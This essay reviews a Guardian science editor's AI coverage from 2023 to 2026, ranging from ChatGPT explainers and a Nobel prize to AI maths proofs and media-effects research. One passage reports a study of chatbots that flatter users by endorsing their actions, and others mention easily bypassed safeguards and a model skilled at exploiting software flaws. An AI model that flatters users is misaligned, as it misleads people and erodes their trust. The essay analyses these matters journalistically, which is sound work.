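Sample's confirmed articles on AI resume in January 2023, after a gap of more than three years. The seven published from then to February 2026 are usually about chatbots, and none is mainly about machines escaping human control. The expert he relied on most was Michael Wooldridge, who doubts much of what people claim for chatbots but also gave Sample his most alarming story of the period.

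### January 2023, before the warnings

Sample explained ChatGPT about six weeks after its public release, in "ChatGPT: what can the extraordinary artificial intelligence chatbot do?" He compared it to a massively scaled-up version of the predictive text on a phone. OpenAI had fed a model hundreds of billions of words, from which it learned which words tend to follow others. Human trainers then supplied example questions and answers, and ranked several of the program's responses to the same question from best to worst. Sample said this second stage made ChatGPT good at working out what users are really asking.

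Wooldridge, who then directed foundational AI research at the Alan Turing Institute, is the only independent expert in the article. He told Sample that these were the first systems he could genuinely get excited about, but that nobody should trust them because they state falsehoods with great confidence. He said ChatGPT would probably give you a decent omelette recipe without knowing what an omelette is. He is sceptical about what the program understands and warns about its false answers, which are the only significant danger in the article.

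Extinction doesn't come up here, although Sample could have raised it. In December 2022, Elon Musk had written on Twitter that ChatGPT was "scary good" and that dangerously strong AI was not far away. Sample quoted only the first remark, then went on to students who were using the program to rescue late assignments. In 2015 he had quoted Musk on AI as an existential threat, but here he presents Musk only as an impressed user.

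Two weeks later, Sample reported that publishers of thousands of scientific journals had banned or restricted ChatGPT. The extract in Slashdot's *Science Journals Ban Listing of ChatGPT as Co-Author on Papers* opens with the fear that the program could "pepper academic literature with flawed and even fabricated research". Sample calls it "fluent but flaky" in his own voice, and enjoys its King James Bible-style instructions for freeing a peanut butter sandwich from a video recorder. But he notes that it can write fake scientific abstracts convincing enough to fool reviewers.

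The people raising the alarm in this story could act on it. Becker's Hospital Review's *ChatGPT can’t be an author, scientific journal editors and publishers say* dates the Guardian report to 26 January, the day Holden Thorp, editor-in-chief of the Science journals, barred AI-written text from work they accept. The ban is a firmer remedy than the oaths and pledges in Sample's earlier articles, though an editor can enforce it only if someone spots the text.

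Both articles came out before the pause letter, so the 2023 warnings can't explain their subject or tone. With ChatGPT, Sample already had a present harm to write about, which any reader could test at home.

### A history and a discovery

"Race to AI" came out on 28 October 2023, four days before the first global AI safety summit opened in Britain. Sample begins in 1958 with the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt and his Perceptron, a program that ran on a five-tonne IBM computer and learned to tell punch cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. Rosenblatt told a New Yorker journalist that it was the first machine capable of an original idea, and the journalist took it for a serious rival to the human brain.

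This is a deflating way to start a history of AI in the week of a summit about its dangers. It pairs a grand claim with a trivial task, and the reader knows that no rival to the brain arrived in 1958. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a simple perceptron cannot learn even to detect whether exactly one of two inputs is on, and interest in such networks fell away for years. The story can also be read as partly vindicating Rosenblatt, who was wrong about his machine but roughly right about the method, since networks descended from his now run ChatGPT. Old hype is a reason to be wary of new predictions, including alarming ones, but it doesn't show which of them will fail.

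In December 2023 Sample reported that researchers at Google DeepMind had made the first scientific discovery with a large language model, using the word "claim" to attribute this to them. Their system, FunSearch, asks a language model to write many short computer programs that might solve a problem. A separate evaluator runs and scores the programs, and FunSearch repeatedly feeds the best ones back to the model, which tries to improve them. The researchers used it to find "cap sets", collections of points in which no three lie on a line, that in some dimensions were larger than any that mathematicians had found.

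Sample explained that the evaluator was necessary because language models make things up. He also sought an opinion from outside the company, from the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers, who thought the method could be a very interesting tool for mathematicians.

### Hinton's warning, in a subordinate clause

Seventeen months after Geoffrey Hinton left Google, Sample covered the Nobel prize in physics that Hinton shared with John Hopfield. The print version, *Two pioneers of AI win Nobel prize in physics* (Sample, 2024), begins with two researchers who helped lay the foundations of modern AI, "although one later warned of its potential harms". Two paragraphs later, Sample recalls that Hinton drew attention the year before by leaving Google and saying that machines might become cleverer than people.

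This is the clearest reference to the 2023 warnings in any of Sample's confirmed articles. The prize was for work from the 1980s, so he could easily have left the warning out, but he put it in the first sentence, before the winners' names. The wording is neutral. He neither endorses Hinton's fear, as he had Russell's in 2019, nor distances himself from it, as he had with the word "apocalyptic" in 2015.

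Sample's first sentence said that "one" of the winners had warned about AI, but both had. Hopfield had signed the pause letter in March 2023, and on the day of the prize he told reporters that he found it unnerving to see such powerful systems at work without understanding how they worked. Mentioning both winners' warnings would have made the sentence more worrying. Sample probably wrote "one" because Hinton's warnings were the famous ones and news of a prize has to go out within hours.

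### Chatbots that flatter

In October 2025 Sample wrote about people who ask chatbots for personal advice. Cheng, a computer scientist at Stanford University, had led a study of what she and her colleagues call social sycophancy (Cheng, 2025). Earlier research had mostly looked at chatbots that agree with a user's stated opinion. Cheng points out that a chatbot can disagree and still flatter. If a user writes that she thinks she did something wrong, the chatbot may contradict her by saying she did what was right for her, which is what she hoped to hear. She will struggle to notice the flattery because there is no correct answer to check the reply against.

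The researchers tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. One comparison used a Reddit forum where members vote on whether someone has behaved badly. Sample's example was a park visitor who couldn't find a bin and tied a bag of rubbish to a branch. Most voters disapproved, but ChatGPT praised the visitor's intention to clean up. In experiments with more than 1,000 volunteers, those who got flattering replies felt more certain that they were right and were less willing to make up after a quarrel. They also rated the flattering chatbot more highly and were more willing to use it again, so a company that trains its product on what users like will tend to make the problem worse. Training on human rankings, which Sample had described in January 2023 as ChatGPT's great improvement, can have this effect.

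Sample led with the researchers' phrase "insidious risks" and told readers that the paper had not yet been peer reviewed. It has since passed review, and Stanford (2026) announced its publication in Science the following March. Sample quoted an outside academic, Alexander Laffer of the University of Winchester, who agreed that the problem was serious and wanted developers to take responsibility for it. Nobody in the article defends the chatbots. A company might have replied that a warm answer can help a distressed person, or that Reddit's voters are a harsh standard. The second objection doesn't apply to the experiments, which measured how flattery affected volunteers without relying on the voters.

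### The Hindenburg warning

Sample's report of 17 February 2026 previewed a lecture that Wooldridge, by then a professor at Oxford, was about to give at the Royal Society. It appeared in print a day later as *AI race 'raises risk of tech Hindenburg disaster'* (Sample, 2026). The Hindenburg was a hydrogen-filled German passenger airship that burned while landing in New Jersey in 1937, killing 36 people. Sample writes in his first sentence that "a leading researcher has warned" that the race to get AI to market makes such a disaster more likely.

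Wooldridge blames commercial pressure, saying companies are so desperate to win customers that they release products before anyone fully understands what they can do or how they fail. He points to the many chatbots whose safeguards users can easily get round. He imagines a software update that makes self-driving cars kill people, an AI-powered hack that grounds the world's airlines, and a big company that collapses because an AI did something stupid, much as the rogue trader Nick Leeson brought down Barings Bank in 1995.

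In the first and third cases a product fails, and in the second, criminals or a hostile state use AI as a tool. None of the cases involves a machine pursuing a plan of its own. The 2023 pause letter had also blamed a race between companies, but its signatories feared minds that their makers could not control. Wooldridge describes the same competition leading to an accident.

He fears most that the public will lose confidence in AI, as it did in airships. Sample opened the Guardian's 2017 series with a very similar worry about a "GM-style" backlash. Both articles mention harm to AI's reputation before harm to people.

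The airship comparison is weaker than its prominence suggests. Aeroplanes were about to replace airships anyway, and Pan American began flying passengers across the Atlantic in 1939. No comparable technology is about to replace AI. The fatal Tesla crash that Sample described in 2017 did not end assisted driving, and a worse accident might bring tighter regulation but leave most AI in use. The comparison also assumes that people can give up a technology once it frightens them. Russell argues that they could not switch off a sufficiently capable machine, so Wooldridge's scenario is more reassuring than Russell's in that respect.

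Further down, Wooldridge sounds like the sceptic of January 2023. He says researchers had hoped for AI that gave sound and complete answers, but got something approximate, very good at some tasks and terrible at others. He says chatbots fail unpredictably and cannot detect their own errors. He would prefer a machine like the computer in the original *Star Trek*, which says in a flat mechanical voice that it has insufficient data. He thinks it is dangerous for companies to make chatbots seem human when they are "glorified spreadsheets".

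He warns that disaster is likely because the systems are less reliable than they appear, whereas Russell worries about systems that are extremely good at achieving the wrong goal. Sample quotes nobody else, which is normal for a lecture preview, but the charge against the companies was specific enough for one of them to answer, as a Microsoft executive did in Sample's 2017 article on universities.

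Sample gives no hint of what Wooldridge thinks about extinction. Wooldridge set out his view in his 2020 book *The Road to Conscious Machines*. One chapter, on how people imagine AI going wrong, deals with the singularity, a supposed point at which machines overtake human intelligence and go on improving themselves. He found this implausible. Another chapter, on how AI might actually go wrong, covers lost jobs, biased algorithms, autonomous weapons and fake news. He disliked what he called the Terminator narrative because it made people worry about something that almost certainly wasn't worth worrying about, and because it drew attention away from problems that deserved it. The book came out before ChatGPT, so it can't show how he took the warnings of 2023, but the "spreadsheets" remark suggests that his view had not changed much.

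### Mythos, and what the proofs changed

Two months later Sample covered a company's warning about its own product. Anthropic had declined to release a model, Mythos Preview, because it was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. In *Mythos* (2026), a *Science Weekly* episode of 21 April, he asked the Guardian's AI reporter, Aisha Down, what the decision revealed about Anthropic's strategy and whether the model might finally lead to more regulation.

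The full title offers only "panic or PR" as explanations for fears about the model, which leaves out the possibility that they are justified. The episode's description is fairer because it includes both Anthropic's claim of a severe risk to economies, public safety and national security and some experts' doubts about the extent of the model's abilities. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the technology, reviewed the public evidence that June in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. These findings make Wooldridge's airline hack somewhat easier to believe, and they mean that neither "panic" nor "PR" was quite right.

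AI results in mathematics tested the other half of Wooldridge's view, his low opinion of what the systems are. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart when a given number of points are placed on a plane. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, he found an arrangement slightly better than a simple grid and conjectured that nobody could do much better. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture, a result the company announced on 20 May 2026. Quanta Magazine calls it the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model, and reports that mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Pagel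 (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, describes the formal proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

After the proof about prime numbers, "glorified spreadsheets" is a poor description of what the best systems can do. But the proof doesn't affect Wooldridge's advice, because he used the phrase to tell people not to mistake a chatbot for a person.

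His point about unpredictable failure also still holds, because a mathematician can discard every failed attempt. If a model has a 1% chance of finding a correct proof on each independent try, and a checker rejects the failures, it has a 99.3% chance of at least one success in 500 tries. If another system controls something in the world and acts correctly 99.9% of the time, with nobody checking, it has the same 99.3% chance of at least one mistake in 5,000 actions. The second system is far more dangerous even though it is far more reliable. FunSearch, which Sample had explained in 2023, needed its evaluator for the same reason, but a self-driving car has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean.

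### Counting the articles

Three of the seven articles are mainly about present harms: the journals' ban, the flattery study and the Hindenburg warning. The maths report and the Nobel report are about achievements. The ChatGPT explainer and "Race to AI" mostly explain how the technology works or where it came from. Of the articles from before ChatGPT, six were on present harms, four on catastrophe and none on achievements.

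The Hindenburg report is the hardest to classify. It goes under present harms here because Wooldridge discusses existing technology, but the earlier count put killer drones under catastrophe, and by that rule this article belongs there too. The ChatGPT explainer could also go under present harms, since Wooldridge spends much of it on false answers. Of the five *Science Weekly* episodes already described, only the one on Mythos was about a national-scale danger. The others covered creative work, mental privacy, benefits to science and the effect of chatbots on people's minds.

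Seven articles in just over three years is a low number for a science editor while AI was constantly in the news, and Sample has very likely written others that a search did not confirm. Reports on new scientific tools are the most likely to be missing, and they would add to the articles about achievements.

### Do extinction stories crowd out present harms?

Wooldridge complained that talk of a robot uprising draws attention away from real problems. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether it has that effect on audiences in "Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms" (2025). They ran three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its immediate effects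 on society or its potential benefits. The researchers then asked participants how worried they were about various dangers.

The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it, but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. Participants started out much more concerned about these immediate harms than about extinction, and remained so whichever headlines they read.

This study is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, that fear of one danger displaces fear of another. It's less informative about newspapers, because the participants answered questions right after reading a few headlines, whereas the Guardian's readers have seen such stories for years. Page space is also limited, so a story about extinction takes room from other stories even if readers can worry about both dangers.
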